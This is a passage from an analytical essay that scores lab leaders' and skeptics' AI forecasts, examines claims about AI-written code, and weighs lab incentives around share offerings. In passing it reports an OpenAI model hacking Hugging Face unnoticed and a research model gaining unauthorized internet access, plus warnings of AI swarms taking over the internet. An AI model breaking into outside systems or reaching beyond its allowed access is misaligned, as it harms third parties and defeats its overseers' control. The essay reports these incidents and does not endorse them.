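| Computing power needed to train an equally good model | Falls at about the usual rate | Falls faster and faster, even after allowing for extra staff and chips |
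| Quality of final results on research problems | Improves at the old rate | Improves faster with each generation |
| Source of the main ideas in new models | Mostly people | Increasingly AI |
| Overall pace of progress | Rises once and levels off | Keeps rising |

TasteVal's final scores currently fit the middle column. METR's result fits either column, because the pace of progress has risen but nobody yet knows whether it will level off. If progress from October 2026 to October 2027 is again almost twice as fast as in the year before, and chips and staff haven't grown unusually quickly, a one-time gain from coding tools will be an unlikely explanation.

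Labs could find out sooner by randomly assigning some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, keeping their computing power equal, and comparing what they discover over several months. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see such a trial. They also want labs to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. A lab that expects superintelligence within months because of recursive self-improvement should already be tracking these numbers.

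## How have the labs' earlier predictions turned out?

Nobody can check yet whether AI research will speed up enough to produce superintelligence, but lab leaders have been putting dates on AI progress for years, and some of those dates have passed. Their predictions about particular skills have mostly come true, sometimes late. None of their predictions of human-level or superhuman intelligence has clearly come true, though most aren't due yet. Several well-known skeptics have also been wrong, because they underestimated AI progress.

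### How to score a prediction

To score a prediction, you need the speaker's exact words, the date they were said, a deadline, a test of success and the outcome. If any of these is missing, the speaker's supporters and critics can each choose the verdict they prefer afterwards.

In a talk on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first prediction has a number and a deadline, although Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The second can't be proved wrong, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. Fortune (2025) left out the "may" in a photo caption, reporting that Amodei said AI would write all code within a year.

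In the same talk, Amodei predicted that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". A probability allows a more precise score. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If Amodei's probability was 75%, his score will be one of these:

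- The models arrive by March 2029: (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625
- They don't: (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The score is also worse, on average, for forecasters who exaggerate their confidence. A forecaster who believes 75% can expect about 0.19 by saying so, but about 0.23 by claiming 95%. Lab leaders rarely give probabilities, though, so most of their predictions can only be marked right or wrong.

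### Predictions from before the labs existed

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." That prediction had failed by 1985. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

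People have also made the opposite of Simon's famous mistakes, by expecting progress to be slower than it was. A few months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was of little use.

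That second finding was a mistake. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the published data didn't classify people as experts or non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person made their prediction, and they agreed with her correction. So the data don't show that experts know no more than anyone else.

We can't learn much about the labs from the clustering at 15 to 25 years either. A prediction 20 years out is safe to make, since few people will remember it when it falls due. Lab leaders now give dates only a few years or months away, when they will probably still have the same jobs. Their predictions are therefore much easier to check, though not necessarily right.

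### The labs' record

The table lists the main dated predictions lab leaders made before September 2026 and where they made them. "Late" means a prediction came true after its deadline, and "untestable" means no outcome could have proved it wrong.

| Speaker and occasion | Made | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind, personal blog | December 2011 | Human-level AI | Around 2028 | Pending |
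| Elon Musk, New York Times interview | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | July 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | August 2023 | An hour's conversation like one with a well-educated person | August 2026 | Met |
| Elon Musk, interview on X | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | End of 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Missed |
| Sam Altman, *Reflections* (blog post) | January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Untestable |
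| Sam Altman, Bloomberg interview | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029, the end of President Trump's term | Pending |
| Dario Amodei, Wall Street Journal interview at Davos | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2027 or not much later | Pending |
| Anthropic, submission to the White House | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Pending |
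| Dario Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed or late |
| Sam Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 | AI that can work out new insights, "likely" | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, livestream | October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, livestream | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Pending |
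| Dario Amodei, Davos | January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | January 2027 | Pending |
| Elon Musk, Davos | January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Pending |

Musk's predictions have been the least reliable. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people within five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, but in 2024 he gave an earlier date, 2025, for AI smarter than any person. He said it was one or two years away in April 2024 and again in January 2026. If his latest prediction turns out to be right, he will deserve little credit, because anyone who keeps predicting that such AI is a year or two away will eventually be right if it arrives at all.

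Legg, by contrast, has kept roughly the same date. In 2011, before most of today's methods existed, he put AGI at around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of AGI by then. He may be wrong, but people can hold him to this prediction.

Altman's prediction of new insights was vague, but it came true by any reasonable standard in October 2026, with OpenAI's 372 mathematical results. He also predicted that agents "may" join the workforce. Without the "may", that prediction would probably have failed, since most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect on their firm's productivity.

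Whether Altman's prediction about AGI has come true depends on which of his later remarks one uses. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive within five years. In late 2025 he said on a podcast that nobody had ever defined the term, and proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. If so, his prediction came true years early. But in August 2026 he told TIME that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there, which would leave the prediction pending.

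### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's submission to the White House is the most important pending prediction because it is an official document with a definition and a near deadline. The company predicted AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every computer interface people use for digital work, and work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks. Officials who read only the submission would have seen a firmer date than Amodei gave four days later at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said two to four years, with a 20 to 30% chance of being wrong.

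Part of Anthropic's prediction may come true on time, at least for tasks like METR's and if a 50% success rate is enough. If METR's time horizon doubles once more at its recent pace, it will reach two work weeks in about March 2027, almost exactly Anthropic's deadline.

The prediction that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines is harder to judge. In mathematics, nearly anyone would accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as work at that level, though a professional mathematician worked on it with Claude. But Anthropic's list also included biology and engineering, where experiments to confirm a discovery may take years. The company could avoid an argument next spring by saying now which results would count and who should judge them.

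### Did AI write 90% of the code?

People still disagree about whether Amodei's March 2025 prediction came true, even though it had a number and a deadline.

The deadline for Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of all code was 10 September 2025. Around then, he was saying that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly.

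That autumn, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that Claude wrote around 50% of merged code, meaning code that engineers add to the company's shared codebase. The share was closer to 90% if it included scripts that are run once and thrown away, but people don't usually count those when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

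The claims rose again in January 2026, when Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful figure for May 2026: Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase. According to a footnote, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. By the stricter measure of merged code, Cherny's figure was too high when he gave it.

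Anthropic's latest figure, from its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, is that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the Spanish-language report *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a single edit or a set of changes. If Anthropic means merged lines, the share rose from over 80% to over 90% in four months. If it means everything, including scripts, its leaders were already claiming 90% a year earlier.

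All of this concerns one company. Amodei was answering the council president's question about AI's effect on jobs, and he spoke of "coding, programming" in general, so most listeners would have thought he meant everyone's code. On that reading, the prediction was far from true. At Google, AI wrote 50% of new code in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Reock's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* surveyed developers at more than 500 organizations, who estimated that AI had written 22% of their merged code in the last quarter of 2025 and 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

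DX, which ran that survey, reported in *AI in engineering* that the share had passed one half by the second quarter. Part of that jump may come from a change of method, since Reock had said DX would start comparing developers' estimates with an automatic count. By contrast, *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in only about 4% of changes to 5,682 widely used open-source projects in the first half of 2026. That figure is a minimum, because many programmers don't mention that they used AI.

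| What counts as "the code" | Around the deadline | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's merged code | 22% (Reock) | More than half (DX) | Missed, and still not true |
| Anthropic's merged code | About 50% (Redwood Research) | Over 80% in May 2026 (Anthropic), and perhaps over 90% in September (Montoro) | About 8 to 12 months late |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | Over 90% | Met, or nearly |

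Amodei's prediction is best counted as a miss. A narrower claim, about his own company, came true about a year later. Amodei himself substituted that claim for the original after the deadline, which is a worse fault than being early. Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion in its post and is more troubled by his failure to admit the mistake than by the mistake itself.

Its author interprets the original prediction as a 65% chance of success within six months. Judged against Anthropic's merged code, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. He himself estimated that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, or until June 2026 at the latest. That estimate may also have been slightly too early.

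However, Amodei was right about the direction and size of the change. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. A forecast in March that the share would stay under a quarter for the next few years would have been much further off than his.

His newer prediction, made at Davos in January 2026, is that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineers' work. That work includes deciding what to build and working out why software fails, so AI writing a high share of the code won't be enough to make the prediction come true.

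### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028 (Cawley, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, 2026). He admitted that OpenAI might fail completely. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target, according to its own measurements.

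OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's time-horizon results make that plausible. Before the deadline, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, over a human intern for most tasks.

The AI still needs a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes them as "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", with people deciding what needs doing. But human interns need supervision too, and having a manager check in once a day doesn't usually mean an intern has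 failed. The target therefore counts as met, though OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring.

The 2028 target is much harder. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, the ability for which the evidence from current models is weakest. The word "researcher" is also at least as flexible as "intern". OpenAI now describes a researcher working "under human supervision", which could mean anything from approving a budget to correcting every experiment. If OpenAI published a test now, outsiders could use it to score the result in March 2028 without relying on the company's definition at that time.

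### The skeptics' record

Skeptics often say AI can't do something "yet", which is no more testable than saying it "may" do something. But some skeptics have made predictions clear enough to score.

| Speaker and occasion | Made | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, Lex Fridman's podcast | January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Never | Failed |
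| Gary Marcus, open letter to Elon Musk | May 2022 | AI won't manage three of five listed tasks | End of 2029 | Pending |
| Bryan Caplan, bet with Matthew Barnett | January 2023 | AI won't get an A on five of six of his economics exams | January 2029 | Failing |
| Gary Marcus, list of predictions for 2025 | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Held |
| Yann LeCun, Davos | January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use today's kind of language model as the main part of an AI system | January 2030 | Pending |

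LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the clearest mistake. He argued that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when the table moves, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. They also handle new versions with different objects and surfaces, which suggests they aren't just repeating an answer that his remark put on the internet. He may still be right that models need more than text to understand the physical world well.

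Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had good evidence for his bet, because ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his exams. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same kind of exam, almost six years before the bet was due to end. He had treated a low score as a sign of how long improvement would take, as did the people who took ARC-AGI-3's launch scores as proof of a long wait.

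Marcus has done better, partly because he chooses his tests carefully. His five tasks were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He offered Musk $100,000 if AI could do any three by the end of 2029, but Musk never took the bet. Models now regularly translate difficult proofs into Lean, so the proof task is nearly met, if it hasn't been already. No robot can reliably cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen. Whether AI manages three tasks by the deadline will probably depend on the film, the novel and the code, and Marcus has reason to worry about those.

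His prediction that 2025 would pass without AGI held, unless one accepts Altman's suggestion that AGI had already arrived. But a prediction of "not this year" is easy to get right. Suppose AGI arrives in the tenth year of a decade. A skeptic who put the chance at 5% every year would have an average Brier score of 0.09, while an enthusiast who said 80% every year would score 0.58. Lower scores are better, so the skeptic does far better, even though anyone who relied on the skeptic's forecasts would have been unprepared when AGI arrived.

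### Why the record settles so little

Six of the lab leaders' predictions in the table have come due and can be checked. Three came true on time and three didn't. Six predictions are too few to measure reliability. Someone who is right 80% of the time would get three or fewer of six right about one time in ten, and someone who is right 20% of the time would get three or more right just as often.

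The six predictions also aren't independent tests. Musk's two misses come from the same habit, and most of the predictions rest on the belief that models will keep improving as labs add computing power, so many of them will come true or fail together. If ten executives expect AGI in 2027 for the same reason, their agreement provides little more evidence than one executive's prediction.

Selective memory also distorts the record, because critics remember Musk's missed dates and companies remember the forecasts that worked. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened, and he probably did expect them. But he was recounting this afterward, and listeners can't know which of the group's other expectations he left out.

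The three predictions that came true on time were about conversation, new insights and well-defined research tasks, while the two outright misses were about AI surpassing human intelligence in general. No lab leader has yet made a prediction of AGI that came true by a test set in advance, so there is no successful case to help judge how far to trust the next one.

Even correcting for the labs' optimism requires a guess. Amodei allowed six months for AI to write 90% of code, and reaching that share of merged code at Anthropic took about 18 months at most. This single case fits two corrections equally well. If Anthropic's predictions run a year late, its date for powerful AI moves from about January 2027 to January 2028, but if things take three times as long as the company expects, the date moves to about September 2030.

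## Do the labs know more than outsiders, and do they gain by overstating?

When Altman or Amodei warns that AI is about to change drastically, there is reason to trust him more than his forecasting record alone would justify, because he may have seen a model that nobody outside his company has used. But his company may also be preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to trust him less.

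### What lab staff see first

Labs use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a routine risk report in August 2026 that it had an internal "Model 2" that was better than Claude Mythos 5, its top public model. A few weeks later, OpenAI's finance chief wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

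In October an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially as the problem gets bigger. 3-SAT is a logic problem in which a computer looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October. People at Anthropic could therefore have known that the hypothesis was false up to ten days before the public did.

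The second case is more worrying. On 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models from the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. An outsider who had said a week earlier that AI couldn't do this would have been wrong and had no way to find out. But outsiders soon had more than the companies' word, because Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

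A flat statement that AI can't do something may be out of date before it is published. But the labs' head start over outsiders covers only models that exist. Anthropic doesn't plan to begin pretraining its next frontier model until January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its staff can extrapolate from smaller experiments, but they can't have seen what that model does.

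Labs don't always know what their existing models are doing, either. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, reportedly nobody at OpenAI noticed for about a week that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration in its own development only after the fact. A company that might miss an acceleration while it is happening can't be very sure when the next one will come.

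### What they stand to gain

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to sell shares to the public. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement and urging an industrywide pause (Fortune, 2026). On 8 June OpenAI announced its own confidential filing, saying it expected the news to leak (InvestmentNews, 2026). At about the same time, Altman published a list of goals that included giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026).

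The timing of the autumn statements fits the same pattern. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era while OpenAI was preparing for an offering. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI hopes the offering will value it at more than $1 trillion. Amodei published his botnet warning six weeks before Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October.

Some overlap between big statements and filings is inevitable. If a lab made one big statement a month at random, the chance of one falling in the week after any given filing would be about one in five. OpenAI's overlap in June was probably deliberate, since the company chose both dates. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* suggests that the timing made Altman's statement look more like public relations. It probably was public relations, but that doesn't mean he disbelieved it. Altman and Amodei were both predicting AGI or something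 like it well before either company filed.

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value in June at $965 billion, so anything that raised it by 1% would add almost $10 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company has also made about $750 billion in computing commitments and must pay a minimum on some of them whether or not customers turn up. A company with commitments this large needs investors to expect enormous growth. It presumably also expected that growth itself when it signed the contracts.

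AI companies have motives to overstate besides raising money from investors. Researchers want to work where the breakthroughs are, so a reputation for being close to AGI helps with hiring. Huang sells more chips if his customers think they are in a race. Politicians are more likely to consult, subsidize or go easy on a company they believe is about to transform the economy.

Labs also have reasons to play things down. A missed prediction is embarrassing, and public alarm can lead to regulation. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, according to SiliconANGLE. Coxon said that executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than they do in private.

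### What they tell investors

US law lets shareholders sue over false statements or important omissions in a share filing, but suing over a podcast remark is much harder. So if lab leaders were exaggerating in interviews, their filings should be more cautious.

Anthropic is more cautious about dates and probabilities in its filing than Amodei has been elsewhere. In September Amodei said a swarm that could take over the internet was 6 to 12 months away. The corresponding warning in the filing is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", with no timeframe (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the filing's passage on existential risk, Anthropic told investors that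 people inside and outside the company had raised concerns, but gave no number (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

In writing, Anthropic is similarly vague about when AI might build its own successor. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told reporters in May that there was a better than 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Anthropic dated the same event "20XX?" in the timeline of *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote.

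In its S-1 filing, Anthropic told investors that AI would transform every sector of the economy more than electricity or the internet had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company plays down the danger considerably to sound like a normal business.

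Before the filing came out, the investor and researcher Azeem Azhar said on X that the best test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it listed extinction as a risk. Anthropic did list it, but the test was easy to pass because listing a risk protects a company if the risk comes true. A careful lawyer would include a risk that the chief executive had discussed in public, whether or not anybody believed it. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's, according to the figures in Mills's article. That length isn't good evidence that Anthropic believes in the extinction risk, since the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose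 computers aren't thought to pose one.

OpenAI hasn't made a filing public, so the nearest equivalent is Friar's post making the case for the business, which came five days after Brockman's greeting. She called Astra the world's most intelligent model and didn't mention AGI. She also wrote that OpenAI's researchers now use 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, and that people still set the priorities and judge the results. That claim is impressive, and much more specific than Brockman's.

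### AGI as a contract term

For several years OpenAI had a legal reason to care when AGI arrived. Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's money and computing power in return for rights to its technology, excluding AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and declaring it could have denied Microsoft rights to OpenAI's most valuable technology.

The two companies later agreed to judge AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, according to a leaked agreement cited by Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*. Because profit also depends on advertising and competitors' prices, a mediocre chatbot might meet that standard while a brilliant system might not.

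In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This was sensible, since OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by denying it. But by September 2026 Brockman was telling reporters that the term no longer had any contractual effect. He could therefore tell them the AGI era had begun without affecting any payments or needing a panel to verify the claim.

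Altman has also used the vocabulary loosely. He has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Gizmodo quotes him as saying earlier in the year that it was "not a super useful term". Gizmodo suggests that he found the term less useful when competitors were ahead. In July he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but by December he was describing the world as only on the eve of it.

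### The changing launch figures

OpenAI also revised the evidence it published for Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post from 3 September and found that several figures had changed within hours. Some changed again by the next evening. The main ones were:

| Figure | First version | Revision | Next | Whom the revision helped |
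|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (how often it made things up) | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | Up to 83% | OpenAI |
| Astra on coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | No further change reported | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | No further change reported | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | No further change reported | Anthropic |
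| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considered reversing it | OpenAI's older model |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6% while its lead over Fable 5.1 changed from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. The ExploitBench revision arguably hurt the launch, because it raised Sol's score and made Astra's improvement look smaller.

OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few points from run to run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of each model's performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because labs are often still changing a model's settings in the last days before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They pointed out that labs can quickly rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, and that OpenAI's technical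 report didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the changes mostly favored OpenAI. That was true on launch day, but the most flattering change, the halved hallucination rate, lasted about a day. The pattern fits haste at least as well as deceit, and none of the revisions is big enough to affect whether Astra is AGI. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 needed no revision but was more misleading, because many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness.

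Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but not while a lab keeps it to itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, level with the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1, whereas Epoch put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1. Calling Astra "the world's most intelligent model" was therefore defensible on Epoch's index but false on Artificial Analysis's.

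### Words and costly acts

Since talk is cheap, it makes sense to look at what labs do. Economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why such acts are more informative than statements:

new belief = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the initial belief that a claim is true, a is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and b is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In this example, the claim is that AGI is less than a year away, and p is 10%. The probabilities in the table are only for illustration.

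| Evidence | If true (a) | If false (b) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab leader says so | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| The lab does something costly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |
| The lab does nothing costly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |

Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true. Lab leaders would announce 90 of the true claims and 540 of the false ones, so only 90 of the 630 announced claims (14%) would be true. They would back 50 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones with some sacrifice, so 50 of those 140 claims (36%) would be true. A sacrifice is stronger evidence than an announcement because a true claim is 5 times as likely as a false one to be backed by a sacrifice, but only 1.5 times as likely to be announced.

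OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Eleven days is a long time for a company racing its competitors, but the pause is much better evidence that OpenAI considered its current models dangerous than that AGI is near. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had good reason to stop for another security failure however far away it thought AGI was. If the chance of a pause was 0.7 with AGI near and 0.5 with AGI far off, the pause would raise a 10% probability that AGI is near to only 13%.

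Anthropic's delay looks more informative at first, because no particular incident prompted it. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior match what people intend). Some headlines wrongly suggested that Anthropic was holding back a finished model. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that make models more capable. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did, so the delay went further than investors had reason to expect.

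Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model was a fairly small sacrifice, though Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At Epoch's long-run trend of 14 points a year on its capabilities index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Anthropic could also keep using its chips in the meantime. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, which came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates. Amodei couldn't have counted on the jump, but a delay is less of a sacrifice when it pleases critics and investors.

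Someone who puts the chance that AGI is near at 10%, and thinks such a delay is twice as likely if it is, should raise that chance to 18%. Anthropic's other new rule deserves less weight. The company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Such a wait slows research least at a lab whose models contribute little to it, so the rule is weak evidence that Anthropic's models contribute a lot.

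### The critics, and staff with little to gain

Hanna and Bender, a sociologist and a linguist, think the term AGI is a more basic problem than exaggerated dates. They argue that it is a vague label that companies define to suit their own finances, and that it makes a program good at predicting words seem qualified to take over public services and science. They also see it as an excuse for abandoning obligations to the public, since politicians who expect AGI to solve climate change or homelessness may not try anything else. They say the results include the Stargate data-center project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

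The $100 billion test is good evidence for Hanna and Bender's point about definitions, and their question about who benefits is worth asking of every announcement. But a motive for making a claim doesn't make it false. Hanna and Bender are selling a book, *The AI Con*, and that is no reason to reject their argument. Their claim that AGI "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology" needs evidence as much as Brockman's greeting does. Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing was easier to defend in June 2025 than it is now, after a year of solved mathematical problems.

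Greed also doesn't explain why people with little to gain say much the same as their employers. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said the company isn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

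Critics call this "doom marketing", or boasting of a product's power by warning about it. That could explain a claim that Claude is dangerously capable, but it doesn't explain well why a senior employee announced, weeks before a share offering, that the company has no plan for controlling what it is building.

The staff's testimony also has limits. People who resign in alarm attract more attention (Coxon's post had more than 115 million views) than people who quietly leave because the work seems overhyped. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reports that many employees at both labs doubt that unreleased models can be released safely, but "many" could be 50 people or 1,000. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the danger by the end of the decade or over the next ten years, not predicting that AGI is months away.

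Above all, people can be sincere and wrong. Herbert Simon had no shares to sell when he made his failed prediction in 1965. Suppose lab staff would sincerely believe AGI was less than a year away in 80% of cases where it was, and in 40% of cases where it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of AGI within a year, and then became certain that the staff meant what they said, should raise that estimate only to 18%. A costly act that proved only the staff's sincerity couldn't raise it any further, so the earlier example reaches 36% only if labs are rarely sincerely mistaken.

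## What do forecasters and researchers outside the labs expect?

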